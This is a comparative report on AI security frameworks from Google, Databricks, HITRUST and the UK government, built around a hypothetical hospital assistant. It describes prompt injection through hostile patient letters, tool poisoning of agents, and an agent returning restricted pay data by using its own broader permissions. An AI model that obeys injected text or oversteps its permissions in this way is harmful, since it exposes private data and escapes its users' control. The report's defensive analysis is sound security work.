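Google's *SAIF Risk Map* shows where each risk enters the system, where people can notice it and where they can reduce it. Prompt injection, for example, enters through the model itself, because a model can confuse instructions with the data it is supposed to process. The weakness doesn't come from a supplier's carelessness, so replacing a supplier won't remove it. People can notice it in the input handling and the model while the system is in use. Organisations can reduce it by filtering inputs and outputs, and by training and evaluating the model against attacks.

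Three controls follow from this. Input validation blocks or restricts hostile queries. In the hospital's case, it would screen a patient's attached letter. Output validation stops or cleans up unsafe text before it reaches a user or another program, so it would check the draft for another patient's details. Adversarial training and testing make the model more robust against hostile inputs. Hospital staff could test the assistant by sending it hostile letters and seeing what it did.

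Google assigns all three controls to both creators and consumers, but the column is headed "Who can implement", so it does not establish who must. The hospital and the model company could each assume that the other was screening the letters. The third control also combines testing with retraining. The hospital can test its assistant but, as with Microsoft's adversarial retraining, it cannot retrain a rented model, so it can carry out only half of the control.

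Google lists the controls that limit the damage from prompt injection under other risks. It notes that an injection can do far more harm in a system that also has insecure plugins or is open to rogue actions, meaning unintended actions by an agent. Under rogue actions it lists agent permissions, which restrict the tools an agent may use and what it may do with them, and agent user control, which requires a person's approval before an agent changes data or acts for someone. These closely resemble the two controls in the hospital's risk register, where the assistant could open only the sender's record and a nurse approved every reply. An engineer who looked up only prompt injection would find neither control. Google links the entries in its text, so a patient reader would find them, but a certifier who copied the controls risk by risk could easily miss the most useful ones.

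### Thirteen questions and a checklist

In October 2024 Google added a questionnaire to the map. Adkins and Venables (2024) said in *SAIF Risk Assessment* that it would help turn a conceptual framework into a checklist people could act on. The questionnaire, *Risk Self Assessment*, has 13 questions. The first is about how the organisation uses generative AI, and most of the others are about safeguards, such as whether it has a complete inventory of its models and datasets. The tool then produces a report that sorts the risks into relevant ones and ones the organisation has already mitigated, with suggested controls for each.

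This is a simple form of tailoring, in which facts about a system determine which items apply to it. Whether the risk of rogue actions applies, for instance, depends only on whether the organisation builds or deploys agents that act for users. An organisation that doesn't can set that risk aside.

The questions cover the risks unevenly, with five on data poisoning and two on prompt injection. One of those two is the question about agents, which measures the organisation's exposure but not its defences. The other is whether the organisation performs adversarial testing and training. The hospital can do only the testing, so neither "yes" nor "no" is fully accurate. None of the 13 questions is about screening prompts or checking output, which are two of the three controls Google recommends against injection. The closest is about large-scale malicious queries, but Google links it to overloading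 and copying the model.

The wording also allows generous answers, because several questions are about "robust" management or "robust" access controls and the organisation judges for itself what counts as robust. Google offers the questionnaire as a way to start conversations, recommends discussing the results with a security professional, and disclaims liability for any loss. It doesn't collect the answers, which should encourage honesty but also means that nobody checks them.

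### Databricks' numbered risks and controls

The Databricks framework is longer and much more specific than Google's. *Databricks AI Security Framework (DASF) Version 1.1* (Khawaja, Pamulapati and Albano, 2024) divides an AI system into 12 components and describes 55 risks. Version 2.0 (Databricks, 2025) keeps the same components and describes 62 risks.

| Stage | Components | Risks in version 2.0 |
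|---|---|---|
| Data operations | Raw data; data preparation; datasets; catalogue and governance | 20 |
| Model operations | Algorithms; evaluation; models; model management | 15 |
| Deployment and serving | Requests to the model; responses from it | 19 |
| Operations and platform | Machine-learning operations; platform security | 8 |

Databricks drew these risks from its customers' deployments, questions and surveys, and from workshops it held with them. Each risk's number starts with its component's number, so prompt injection, the first risk in the ninth component, is 9.1. The controls are numbered separately, and one control can address many risks. DASF 1, single sign-on with multi-factor authentication, is listed for 23 of the 62 risks. Databricks also marks which of six kinds of model each risk applies to, from predictive models to language models that another company hosts. It labels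 each control by the effort it takes on Databricks' own platform. Some are on by default, some need a setting changed, and others need substantial work.

Numbering helps in crosswalks and audit reports because "DASF 37" is harder to misread than "monitoring". The totals are much less informative. Databricks' list is about four times as long as Google's 15, but some of its entries repeat: model inversion appears as both 8.4 and 9.2, and "ineffective storage and encryption" as both 1.4 and 3.2. Databricks also declares evasion attacks, one of the main threats to the hospital's sorting model, out of scope for version 2.0, although two entries mention hostile inputs of that kind.

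Databricks lists fourteen controls against prompt injection, compared with Google's three. It ranks them from the outer perimeter inwards, so sign-on and restrictions on network addresses come first, and model encryption comes before the filters known as guardrails. None of the early entries would stop a letter that a patient with a valid account attached in good faith. The most relevant advice is to put a gate in front of the model, reject any input that doesn't fit the expected form, and return no more information than necessary. This advice appears under DASF 32, a control for managing several suppliers of language models, but the control's description in the catalogue covers access keys and rate limits and doesn't mention the gate. An assessor working from the catalogue would therefore inspect the hospital's keys but not check whether anyone screens the letters.

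The changes between versions are easier to follow in a table.

| Version | Date | Components | Risks | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | September 2024 | 12 | 55 | |
| 2.0 | February 2025 | 12 | 62 | Systems that combine several models and tools; business impacts; links to ten outside standards and frameworks; worksheets for choosing controls |
| 3.0 | March 2026 | 13 | 97 | A new component for agents |

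The number of controls is less certain. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported 64 for version 2.0, but Databricks (2026) gives 67 for the same version. Version 3.0 has 73. Databricks says in one passage that it added six controls and in another that it added seven, but the new ones run from DASF 68 to DASF 73, which makes six. The discrepancy is harmless in a white paper, but anyone who bases a certification requirement on one of these controls should record its number and version rather than rely on the totals.

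### Two ways to cover agents

All 35 risks that Databricks added in 2026 concern agents. They fall into three groups: the agent's memory and planning, the servers that offer it tools, and the software that connects it to those servers. The last two groups deal with the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to outside tools. One of the risks is tool poisoning, in which an attacker plants malicious behaviour in a tool's definition, where an agent will encounter it.

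Databricks illustrates the underlying problem with an example that involves no attacker. An employee with ordinary access rights asks an agent to summarise the quarter's revenue and explain how executive pay affects margins. Because the agent serves many people with different needs, it can use both a sales tool and a restricted personnel tool. It consults both and returns a summary that includes pay data the employee has no right to see. The software works as designed, but the employee has in effect borrowed the agent's permissions. If the agent could use only the permissions of the person asking, the personnel tool would return nothing.

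According to Databricks, the danger rises sharply when an agent has private data, reads material from untrusted sources and can act on the results. The software developer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The hospital's assistant nearly meets all three conditions, since it reads medical records and patients' letters and writes replies that are sent outside the hospital. Removing any one condition reduces the risk, and the nurse's approval largely removes the assistant's ability to act on its own. But Veuve, Khawaja and colleagues point out in *Agentic AI Security* that overwhelming a human reviewer with requests creates a new weakness. A nurse who approves hundreds of drafts a day may stop reading them closely.

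Google covered agents without adding any risks to its map. It drew a second, more detailed diagram for them, rewrote its control on permissions and added a control on observability, which requires logs of an agent's actions, tool use and reasoning. Díaz, Kern and Olive, in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, name rogue actions and sensitive data disclosure as the key risks, both of which were already on the map. Curry and Chuvakin (2026), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, recommend that agents pass the user's own identity and permissions to every tool they use, which is also the remedy in Databricks' example.

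The two approaches are closer than they look from the numbers. Veuve and colleagues announce six new controls, but the eight they then list by number, which include least privilege, human oversight and isolation, are all numbered below 68, so much of the protection for agents evidently comes from controls that Databricks already had. The longer list of risks may still help a designer think of attacks, but for an assessor, who examines safeguards, version 3.0 is a smaller change than one would expect from its 35 new risks.

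Snowflake, which also sells a data platform, has a framework built around data, models and agents. Its *Securing the Agentic Enterprise Starts with the Data* argues that organisations should govern agents where their data and existing controls already are, and should build security into the model, the data layer and the software that runs the agent before deployment. The technical case for this is good, because a restriction on the data itself holds even if an attacker takes over the agent's instructions. Snowflake also has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because it stores its customers' data.

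### The Coalition for Secure AI

Google reports that it drew on SAIF's principles to help form the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry body whose founding members include Amazon, Anthropic, Cisco, Microsoft and OpenAI. By October 2024, 35 partners had launched three workstreams, on software supply chains, preparing defenders and AI risk governance. Adkins and Venables linked the questionnaire's report to the risk governance workstream.

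The donation followed in September 2025. The announcement that Curry and Beanish link to refers to SAIF "data", while Curry and Chuvakin write of SAIF "components" without listing them. Google still publishes and revises the risk map on its own site, for instance with the new control on observability. CoSAI can now develop the donated material independently, so the two versions may diverge, and Google's additions for agents may not be in both. A crosswalk that refers to "the SAIF risk map" should therefore give the publisher and the date.

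### What the reader has to supply

Google's controls are still hard to test when judged by actor, action, frequency and record. Google names who could act, but it describes the actions broadly and gives no frequencies. For example, it recommends red teaming against every risk but sets no interval, and it tells those responsible for governance to audit controls and track progress "regularly". Observability comes closest to a testable requirement because logs are a record that an outsider can read, but the hospital would still have to decide how long to keep them and who should review them.

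Databricks' framework does better on actions. An auditor can quickly check whether an organisation restricts logins to certain network addresses, as DASF 3 recommends. DASF 37 has the platform record every request to a model and every response, which would be excellent evidence after an incident. But an organisation could satisfy the description without anyone reading the log.

The bigger gap is the lack of a pass mark. Suppose the hospital has put in place nine of the fourteen controls against prompt injection. Whether that is enough depends on which nine, and Databricks leaves each organisation to choose according to its appetite for risk. That is reasonable advice for a security manager, who knows the system and bears the consequences, but it gives the neighbouring clinic nothing to rely on. If the hospital said that it "follows SAIF" or "uses DASF", the clinic would know that it had consulted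 a good framework, but not whether its controls were sufficient.

There is also little evidence on whether following these documents makes systems safer. Databricks says its experience shows that the guidelines help customers build more secure systems, but it gives no figures. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2025) called SAIF a "concise, actionable playbook" and put it in the "Assess" category of its regular review of technologies. This favourable opinion comes from people who build systems, but it is about how useful SAIF is to a team rather than how many attacks it prevents.

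### Whose products supply the controls

A company that sells security or data products has a motive to list the problems its products solve, and this concern applies most to Databricks. It acknowledges that it "mostly did this work for our customers", and it advertises the controls as built into its own platform. The entry on data quality checks describes a Databricks product that performs them. Several platform security controls concern Databricks' own staff, including its incident response team and the limits on its employees' access to customers' systems. The recommended control for the risk of failing to comply with regulations is hard to distinguish from a sales pitch, since it consists of building on a compliant platform.

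Databricks replies that its controls are "platform-agnostic" and that any organisation can implement them on any data and AI platform. On this account, the product references are there to help existing customers act on the advice. A companion spreadsheet lists other companies' tools and matches the controls to outside standards.

This defence holds for much of the list. Classifying data by sensitivity is good practice whoever sells the software, and customers can easily adapt the entry on employees' access to ask any supplier whether its staff can see their data and whether it logs that access. The defence holds less well for entries that simply describe what Databricks does, because another company's customers can't act on them until someone rewrites them.

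Google's claim to neutrality is stronger, largely because it describes its controls and its products in separate documents. The SAIF control on input validation is to "block or restrict adversarial queries to AI models", and it names no product. Google's products appear in a separate guide, in which Curry and Beanish match each "technology-agnostic" control first to what Google already does and then to what the customer could add. Curry and Chuvakin recommend a dedicated AI firewall and give Google's Model Armor as the example. A reader can accept the control and buy a firewall from another company. Model Armor also works with other companies' models, so using it doesn't tie the reader to Google's models.

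Even a neutrally worded framework can leave out safeguards that the company did not think of. Google's 24 controls do not include doing the job without a language model, although that would be the cheapest protection for some tasks. CoSAI's broad membership makes it harder for one company to favour its own products, but most of the founding members sell AI, cloud or security products, so they are prone to the same omission. Google and Databricks do both recommend narrow permissions and human approval, which often require no new product. Commercial interest seems to have affected the examples and emphasis more than it has kept useful safeguards off the lists.

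The company lists are also no longer independent of the standards that might be used to check them. HITRUST cites company frameworks as sources for its requirements, and Databricks in turn matches its controls to HITRUST. An item may therefore appear in both a company list and a standard only because one took it from the other.

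## 2024: HITRUST's certification for deployed AI systems

In November 2024, HITRUST launched a security certification for deployed AI systems (HITRUST, 2024). Unlike Google's and Databricks' frameworks, it has a pass mark. HITRUST compared company frameworks with official guidance while writing the requirements, and it published the passages it had matched to each requirement. This makes the certification the best-documented case of company advice being turned into requirements an assessor can test.

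HITRUST is an American company long associated with healthcare, though it now certifies organisations in many industries (Catugal, 2026, *HITRUST adds AI security tools & third-party risk updates*). Its main standard, the HITRUST CSF, is a catalogue of security requirements that draws on many outside laws and standards. An organisation chooses one of three assessments of increasing size, called e1, i1 and r2. An outside firm approved by HITRUST carries out the assessment, and HITRUST rechecks a sample of the work before deciding whether to issue a certificate. HITRUST therefore writes the requirements, approves the assessors and issues the certificates, whereas separate bodies do these three jobs for an ISO certificate.

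HITRUST argued that the industry already had plenty of AI standards but no reliable way to measure whether organisations had put them into practice. HITRUST has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells such measurements, but the frameworks published up to then support it.

### Who can apply

The certificate is for AI providers, which HITRUST divides into application providers, such as a hospital, and platform providers, such as the company whose language model the hospital rents. Organisations that only use someone else's system can't apply, and neither can partners that supply datasets or testing. HITRUST certifies only installed systems, so a developer that writes an AI program for the hospital can't have the program certified, though the hospital can apply for its own installation.

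A system needs very little AI to qualify for HITRUST's certification. HITRUST accepts anything from a large language model to a linear regression, as long as the applicant's jurisdiction hasn't banned that use of AI. One of its examples is a vendor whose software gathers online reviews and uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to turn them into a report. The vendor qualifies because its software is integrated with the model, even though it hasn't trained or adjusted the model itself. A lender qualifies with an expert system, an older kind of AI that applies rules written by people, even though a loan officer makes the final decision. HDAI, whose software condenses hundreds of a patient's medical encounters into a one-page summary, is one company that has announced a certificate.

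HITRUST (2024) strongly recommends the AI assessment to organisations whose systems contain AI but doesn't require it for an ordinary HITRUST certificate. Applicants also choose which of their AI platforms to include. A supplier can therefore hold a HITRUST certificate even if no assessor has examined the AI in the product it sells.

### Twenty-one sources and three rules

To find out which safeguards people recommend for AI systems, HITRUST compared 21 documents.

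| Publisher | Documents | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | 4 | Terminology, trustworthiness, governance, and the management system standard ISO/IEC 42001 |
| OWASP | 4 | The AI Exchange, two top-ten lists of risks, and a checklist for language models |
| US government bodies | 5 | NIST's taxonomy of attacks, and guidance from the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the Treasury and Homeland Security |
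| ENISA and the UK government | 2 | Securing machine learning, and using generative AI in government |
| MITRE, a non-profit research organisation | 1 | The safeguards in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems |
| Companies | 5 | Frameworks from Databricks, Google and Snowflake, a toolkit from the compliance software firm Anecdotes, and a threat report from the AI security firm HiddenLayer |

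HITRUST used version 1.1 of the Databricks framework and the June 2023 version of Google's SAIF, so it worked from SAIF's six core elements rather than the more specific risk map. Microsoft's 2021 assessment and Germany's AIC4 are not on the list.

HITRUST discarded a recommendation if it met any of three conditions:

- It had nothing to do with the security of deployed AI systems.
- It was meant for people who use AI rather than organisations that deploy it.
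- It dealt with an ordinary security threat that AI neither creates nor makes worse, such as source code leaking from a badly configured repository.

The third rule removed a lot of sound advice. Single sign-on with multi-factor authentication, a key item on the Databricks list, is ordinary security in this sense. HITRUST could drop such items because in 2024 the AI certificate also required passing an e1, i1 or r2 assessment, which covered them.

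HITRUST used the comparison to limit its own bias and to learn which safeguards organisations generally do and don't employ. It didn't aim to include every remaining recommendation. Agreement among published lists is a reasonable guide to what organisations employ, although the lists borrow from one another. The method also makes safeguards against new attacks less likely to be included, because few authors have written about them yet.

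HITRUST also consulted an AI working group. The nine members it names include one from Databricks, one from Microsoft, two from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and three from the large health companies Optum and Johnson & Johnson. The Databricks member, Arun Pamulapati, had co-written the Databricks framework. On its podcast, HITRUST also interviewed people who had written several of the documents, and HITRUST's *How robust is your AI assurance?* lists Omar Khawaja, the Databricks framework's lead author, as the first guest of that season.

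These people knew how AI platforms work and which safeguards are practical. Their employers also stood to gain from requirements that their products already met. None of the 44 resulting requirements has a product name in its title, an improvement on the Databricks list, but the published record doesn't show who asked for which requirements.

By the launch, HITRUST had formally incorporated only three of the 21 documents into the CSF, all from OWASP. A HITRUST certificate is therefore not evidence that an organisation follows SAIF or the Databricks framework.

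### From general advice to a threat register

The first of the 44 requirements is to identify the security threats to the AI system. HITRUST lists where other documents discuss the same subject, including these passages from three of the companies:

| Company document | Passage |
|---|---|
| Google's SAIF | Understand which threats matter for the organisation's uses and types of AI |
| Google's SAIF | Keep up with new attacks, including prompt injection, data poisoning and evasion |
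| Google's SAIF | Set up a framework for managing model risk, and a team that understands AI risks |
| Databricks AI Security Framework | Control 38, on managing vulnerabilities in the platform |
| HiddenLayer's threat report | A recommendation on risk assessment and threat modelling |

HITRUST also cites OWASP's checklist, the UK government's guidance and ENISA. It presents all these passages as places where the subject is "discussed", so a citation doesn't prove that HITRUST took the requirement from that passage. The second SAIF passage does look like a source, since it names the same three attacks that HITRUST gives as examples: evasion, poisoning and prompt injection. Databricks' control 38 is a much looser match, because vulnerability management mostly means finding and fixing flaws in software, and a hospital could do that well without considering that a patient might attach a hostile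 letter.

The SAIF passages are too general to test. HITRUST's requirement has five elements, and the assessor scores each one:

1. The organisation identifies the relevant AI threats before it deploys a new model.
2. It does so again regularly, at least every six months.
3. It also does so when a security incident involves the AI system.
4. It keeps a threat register that describes each threat.
5. The register names the part of the system that each threat affects, such as the training data or the model.

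The requirement now specifies the action, its frequency and the record to keep. It names the actor only as "the organization", but a separate HITRUST requirement covers assigning roles for AI. HITRUST also states that the register requirement is a dual responsibility, so the hospital and the model company must each keep a register and cannot rely on the other's.

The two compulsory fields leave out likelihood, impact and controls, which a useful register needs. HITRUST covers part of this in its next requirement, threat modelling. The organisation must evaluate its exposure to each threat, list its existing countermeasures and decide whether it needs more. A third requirement is to test those countermeasures, for instance through red teaming. HITRUST explains the three requirements as questions: what can go wrong, what the organisation is doing about it, and whether that works.

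For the first requirement, HITRUST suggests that the assessor sample the threat register to confirm that the organisation has identified and documented all its AI threats. Sampling can confirm that the listed threats have proper entries, but it can't reveal a threat that nobody listed. If the hospital had never thought of prompt injection, every sampled entry could still be in order. To check for omissions, the assessor would have to start from an outside list, such as HITRUST's own list of threats, and look for each one in the register. The procedure is only illustrative, so the assessor is free to do this.

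The three occasions also leave a gap when an existing system is given new abilities. If the hospital let its existing assistant book appointments, that wouldn't count as a new model or an incident, so the next threat review under this requirement could be almost six months away. A separate HITRUST requirement on controlling changes to a language model's tools gives the hospital a second chance to notice the new risk.

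### How the scores become a certificate

HITRUST can score each requirement at five levels of maturity. For the threat register, they work roughly as follows.

| Level | What the assessor looks for |
|---|---|
| Policy | A rule that the hospital identifies AI threats on the three occasions |
| Procedure | Instructions for carrying out the review and updating the register |
| Implemented | The register itself, with signs that the reviews took place on time |
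| Measured | A check on how well this works, such as the percentage of threats documented correctly |
| Managed | Evidence that the hospital dealt with the problems it found |

The number of levels scored depends on the assessment. In ai1, the version attached to an e1 or i1, the assessor scores only implementation. In ai2, the version attached to an r2, the assessor must score policy, procedure and implementation, while measurement and management are optional, according to HITRUST. The specification describes tests for all five levels under every requirement, but a certified organisation has not necessarily passed them all.

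To earn the certificate, an organisation must average at least 83 across its AI requirements in an ai1 assessment, or 62 in an ai2. The two averages cover different levels, so the higher threshold doesn't in itself make ai1 stricter. An organisation that follows the required practices but has documented little would do better under ai1.

An average also lets strong results make up for weak ones. In an ai1 assessment with 44 requirements, an organisation with full marks on 37 and nothing on the other seven would average 84 and pass. In principle, the seven could include input filtering, output filtering and limits on what the language model can access, the safeguards that matter most against a hostile letter. HITRUST has rules for when a low score calls for a corrective action plan, and it says that applicants don't need to implement everything fully. The r2 leaves less room for this because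 every subject area must average at least 62 with the AI requirements included. An organisation with a cluster of AI failures in one area can therefore lose both certificates.

A customer should therefore ask for the certification report, not just the letter. HITRUST issues both, and the report includes results by control. If the organisation misses the pass mark, HITRUST still issues a report but labels it "validated only", which makes the result sound better than it is.

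In 2024 the assessors were new to this subject too. A working group of assessment firms recommended that each team combine knowledge of AI, security and regulation, but it decided against recommending any professional qualification in AI because the field was too young. It suggested that a firm with no experience of assessing AI consider putting a letter on file explaining how it had compensated, for example through training. HITRUST also reviews a sample of the results, which gives some protection against an inexperienced team.

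### Thirteen threats

HITRUST's *AI security threats* describes a similar comparison of official and commercial sources for the threats themselves. The result is a list of 13.

| Group | Threats |
|---|---|
| Availability | Denial of service |
| Inputs | Evasion; model extraction and theft; model inversion; prompt injection |
| Poisoning | Data poisoning; model poisoning |
| Supply chain | Compromised models or code from others; compromised training datasets from others |
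| Language models | Confabulation; excessive agency; sensitive information in output; harmful code generation |

Most of these also appear in Google's or Databricks' lists. Confabulation, in which a model confidently states something false, is a less obvious choice because it doesn't require an attacker. HITRUST's certification excludes safety, meaning harm that an AI system does to people, but a made-up dose in the hospital's reply to a patient would be both a confabulation and a safety problem. An assessor would examine only those safeguards against such an error that are among the 44 requirements.

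### Forty-four requirements

The specification sorts the requirements into twelve topics.

| Topic | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Threat management | 3 | Identifying threats; threat modelling; red teaming |
| Governance and oversight | 3 | Assigned roles; people can intervene |
| Software development | 8 | Version control; changes to models and tools; checking where AI assets came from |
| Legal and compliance | 2 | Limits on the use of data |
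| Supply chain | 3 | Checks on AI suppliers; security requirements passed on to them |
| Model robustness | 3 | Data minimisation; less precise output |
| Access | 7 | Limits on requests; least privilege for generative models |
| Encryption | 2 | Data in transit and in storage |
| Logging and monitoring | 3 | Records of inputs and outputs; watching for suspicious changes |
| Documentation and inventory | 4 | List of deployed systems; catalogue of trusted data sources |
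| Filtering | 4 | Cleaning datasets; screening inputs and outputs |
| Resilience | 2 | Incident response; backups |

These numbers come from counting the requirements listed under each topic. HITRUST's summary table also adds up to 44 but differs for half of the topics. For example, it lists six requirements for software development instead of eight, and five for model robustness instead of three. The discrepancy doesn't affect certification, because the AI pass mark is an average over all the requirements, but counting the entries is a better basis for comparing HITRUST's emphasis with another framework's.

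This list covers Microsoft's 2021 themes, with requirements for version numbers, trusted data sources, logs and recovery, and adds entries on language models, which Microsoft had not covered. It also includes counterparts to the two controls in the hospital's risk register. Restricting the assistant to the sender's record is a case of least privilege, and the nurse's approval satisfies the requirement that people can intervene. The hospital's practice is stricter than that requirement's title, because the nurse must approve every reply rather than just be able to step in. Both requirements apply to every generative system, whichever threats its owner has in mind, so they are harder to overlook than on Google's risk map.

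### Three questions decide the length

Applicants don't always have to meet all 44 requirements. They answer three questions in HITRUST's software, which selects requirements based on the answers.

| Question | Hospital's answer | Effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which types of model does the system use? | Predictive and generative | 27 basic requirements, 9 more for predictive models and 5 more for generative ones | 41 |
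| Did anyone use confidential or regulated data to train or tune the model, or to add to its prompts? | Yes, patient records | 3 more, on encryption, data minimisation and robustness | 44 |
| Are the model's design and parameters confidential to the organisation? | Either answer | Nothing new | 44 |

The third question can add two requirements, on encryption and data minimisation, but the hospital already has both because of its patient data. A system that runs on hand-written rules gets 27 requirements regardless of the other answers.

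HITRUST says that sensitive data adds three requirements, which would bring the total for a system with only a predictive model from 36 to 39, but its table of totals gives 38. This discrepancy doesn't affect the hospital, because its generative model already puts it on the longest list of requirements.

In the 2024 version, these requirements were added to those of the ordinary assessment. The e1 had 44 requirements and the i1 had 182, so the hospital would have faced a total of 88 with an e1 or 226 with an i1. If an assessment covers several systems, the most demanding one determines the answers to the second and third questions. A harmless internal tool may therefore face extra requirements if the hospital assesses it together with the assistant.

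Unlike much of Google's questionnaire, HITRUST's three questions are factual, and an outsider can check the answers. But none of them is about what the system can do. In 2024, a chatbot that only answers questions and an agent that can transfer money would have received the same list if they used the same type of model and equally sensitive data. An assessor could still treat them differently when judging whether permissions were tight enough.

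### Microsoft's layers and inherited results

Microsoft's shared responsibility model shaped the certification, although Microsoft's 2021 assessment may be missing from HITRUST's sources. The model divides an AI system into layers so that suppliers and customers can agree on who secures what. HITRUST says its own three layers are consistent with this model and with *Guardians of AI*, a 2024 book by R. Diver.

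| Layer | What it contains | In the hospital's case | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage | People working with the AI | Nurses reading and editing drafts | No |
| Application | The interface, the material added to prompts, and the tools the model can use | The portal and its link to patient records | Yes |
| Platform | The model, the servers that run it, and the tools used to build it | The rented language model | Yes |

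The layers describe functions rather than companies, so one organisation can occupy several. The hospital trained and runs its own sorting model, which makes it the platform provider for that model as well as the application provider.

HITRUST uses inheritance for safeguards that a supplier operates. If the model company has already passed a requirement in its own HITRUST assessment, the hospital may reuse the result. HITRUST decided how far each of the 44 requirements can be inherited.

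| Inheritance | Requirements | Reason | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | The application provider must act alone, or it and its suppliers must each act or agree something between them | Assigning roles; writing security requirements into a contract |
| Partial | 21 | Each company secures its own layer | Logging inputs and outputs |
| Full | 4 | The platform provider or the model's creator may be solely responsible | Restricting access to the model |

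HITRUST counts 57% of the requirements, or 25, as at least partly inheritable, but for 21 of those the hospital may still have to show that it has secured its own layer. It can't inherit anything for its sorting model, because that model has no supplier. HITRUST says elsewhere that healthcare companies may be able to inherit 85% of an ordinary assessment from a certified cloud provider, so deploying AI leaves more of the work with the customer than renting servers does.

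For the hospital to inherit a result, the model company must also take part in HITRUST's inheritance programme and have included the AI requirements in an assessment that others can draw on. The 57% is therefore a maximum, and a hospital whose model company has never gone through this process inherits nothing.

The type of assessment makes a large difference in that situation. HITRUST lets applicants for an e1, i1 or ai1 leave out requirements that a supplier performs, but forbids this for an r2 and therefore for an ai2. An ai1 certificate for the hospital's assistant could thus exclude the model company's part of the work. The neighbouring clinic would need to check the certificate's scope to know whether anyone had assessed how the model company protects the language model.

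### What the certificate leaves out

Customers are most likely to be surprised that the certification excludes the usage layer, which includes staff training and acceptable-use policies. An assessor would examine whether the assistant's design lets a nurse intervene, but not whether the nurses read the drafts before approving them. HITRUST planned to add requirements for the usage layer in version 12 of the CSF, which it expected to release in the second half of 2025. In late October 2026, the latest version was still 11.9.

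The certification also leaves out ethics, privacy and safety. An assessor checks how the hospital protects its patient data but not whether patients consented to its use in training, and a biased sorting model could pass. HITRUST sells a separate AI risk management assessment that addresses these questions. It describes the certification as a complement to the EU AI Act, because the certification touches on most of the Act's security obligations for high-risk systems but not on its obligations concerning fundamental rights.

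The certification is also limited by the time between assessments. An ai1 certificate lasts one year, and an ai2 certificate lasts two if the organisation passes an interim check of sampled requirements after the first year. If the hospital replaced its language model between assessments, it would have to identify threats and repeat its threat modelling before the change, but the assessor might not see whether it had done so until the next assessment.

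### Changes since the launch

HITRUST has revised the CSF several times since 2024, and the changes affect both the totals and the logic of the certification.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Version 11.7 cuts the e1 from 44 requirements to 43, keeps the i1 at 182, and adds a crosswalk to BSI's C5 cloud criteria |
| May 2026 | Version 11.8 adds a crosswalk to OWASP's 2025 list of risks to language-model applications |
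| May 2026 | HITRUST offers the AI certification on its own |
| October 2026 | Version 11.9 adds coverage of agents; the AI assessment has 55 requirements |

HITRUST (2025) explained that the e1 shrank because of a wider effort to streamline the smaller assessments. The hospital's total with an e1 would have fallen from 88 to 87 requirements. If neither the e1 nor the i1 has changed in size since version 11.7, the longest assessment, with 55 AI requirements, would now have 98 requirements with an e1 or 237 with an i1. HITRUST (2026) announced a crosswalk in version 11.8 that lets organisations match their controls to a newer OWASP list than the one HITRUST used in 2024. The crosswalk does not replace any of the AI requirements.

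The standalone certificate is a bigger change. In 2024 HITRUST refused to offer one because it held that nobody could give meaningful assurance about AI without also assessing the application, the cloud services and the data centre underneath. HITRUST's *AI Trust Requires More Than AI Ambition* now recommends the standalone option as a more direct path for organisations that adopt AI at different speeds. This commercial reason doesn't address the earlier technical objection. HITRUST had also left ordinary security out of the AI requirements because the accompanying assessment covered it. A customer who receives a standalone certificate should ask what evidence there is for the rest of the system, starting with who can log in to it.

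HITRUST had addressed agents to some extent before 2026. Its 2024 specification treated them as one kind of tool that a language model can use, listed excessive agency as a threat, and had requirements for least privilege and for changes to tools. Catugal reports that the 55 current requirements address threats from agents as well as from generative AI and language models. According to HITRUST's *Addressing the AI Security Chasm*, strong permissions, human oversight, input and output filtering, and the separation of AI components can limit what an agent accesses and does. The 2024 list had requirements for the first three but none specifically for separating components. Separation would help the hospital if, for example, the part of the assistant that reads patients' letters had no direct connection to the part that opens records.

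Other changes in version 11.9 address attackers' use of AI. After Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos model, HITRUST proposed updates to the e1, i1 and r2 aimed at finding, ranking and fixing software flaws faster. It received more than 70 comments, some of which asked for clearer wording and more guidance on how to test the requirements.

HITRUST reviews threat reports to decide whether its requirements are still adequate. For the first quarter of 2026, it examined 4,761 articles and concluded that the AI certification had requirements addressing over 97% of attackers' techniques. This figure does not measure how often certified systems withstand those techniques. It also did not mean that the list of requirements was nearly complete, because version 11.9 extended the coverage of agents months after HITRUST published the figure.

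HITRUST now wants its certificates to replace some customer questionnaires. Catugal describes a new tool that uses AI and an organisation's existing HITRUST evidence to answer up to 70% of common questions, with 90% accuracy for organisations with r2 certification. On an 80-question form, it would answer up to 56 questions and get five or six of those wrong. HITRUST says this would save the hospital about seven hours, but someone would have to find the wrong answers before the clinic relied on them.

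## 2024 to 2026: The British code and the European standard

HITRUST turned published advice into requirements for a certificate it sells. The British government used similar advice to write a public baseline. ETSI, one of Europe's three official standards organisations, then adopted the British text almost word for word. Each document cites its sources, so a reader can trace an item from a company's web page to a European standard.

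### The commissioned mapping

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) began by paying Mindgard, an AI security company, to collect existing recommendations. *Cyber Security for AI Recommendations* (Garraghan, 2024) lists 45 recommendations from 67 publications, most of them dated between January 2020 and 12 January 2024. Thirty publications were academic, 18 came from government bodies, 14 from technology companies, four from cross-sector initiatives such as OWASP, and one from the news. The paper leaves out formal standards because many were unfinished and most were behind paywalls.

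Garraghan counts 12 technology companies but does not list them. The citations for individual recommendations are to documents from eight firms: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Cisco, Deloitte, Nvidia, OpenAI and Hugging Face.

| Company | Document | A recommendation that cites it |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Guide to the Secure AI Framework (2023) | Keep up with new attacks |
| Microsoft | Web pages on AI security (2022), a guide to its content filter (2023) and a security testing toolkit | Clean the training data |
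| Amazon | Guide to adopting AI in its cloud (2023) | Monitor how people use the model |
| Cisco | Responsible AI Framework (2022) | Document data, models, code and prompts |
| Deloitte | Paper on securing generative AI (2023) | Keep an inventory of AI projects |
| Nvidia | Guardrails software and a blog post (both 2023) | Attack the system to test it |
| OpenAI | Announcement of ChatGPT | Control access to models and data |
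| Hugging Face | A file format for models | Store models in a safer format |

The Google document is the guide to SAIF's six core elements, which HITRUST also used, so any agreement between HITRUST and the British text may come from Google. Databricks isn't in the reference list. The 2022 Microsoft entry has a title but no web address, so it doesn't show whether Garraghan used the sixteen-entry assessment of 2021.

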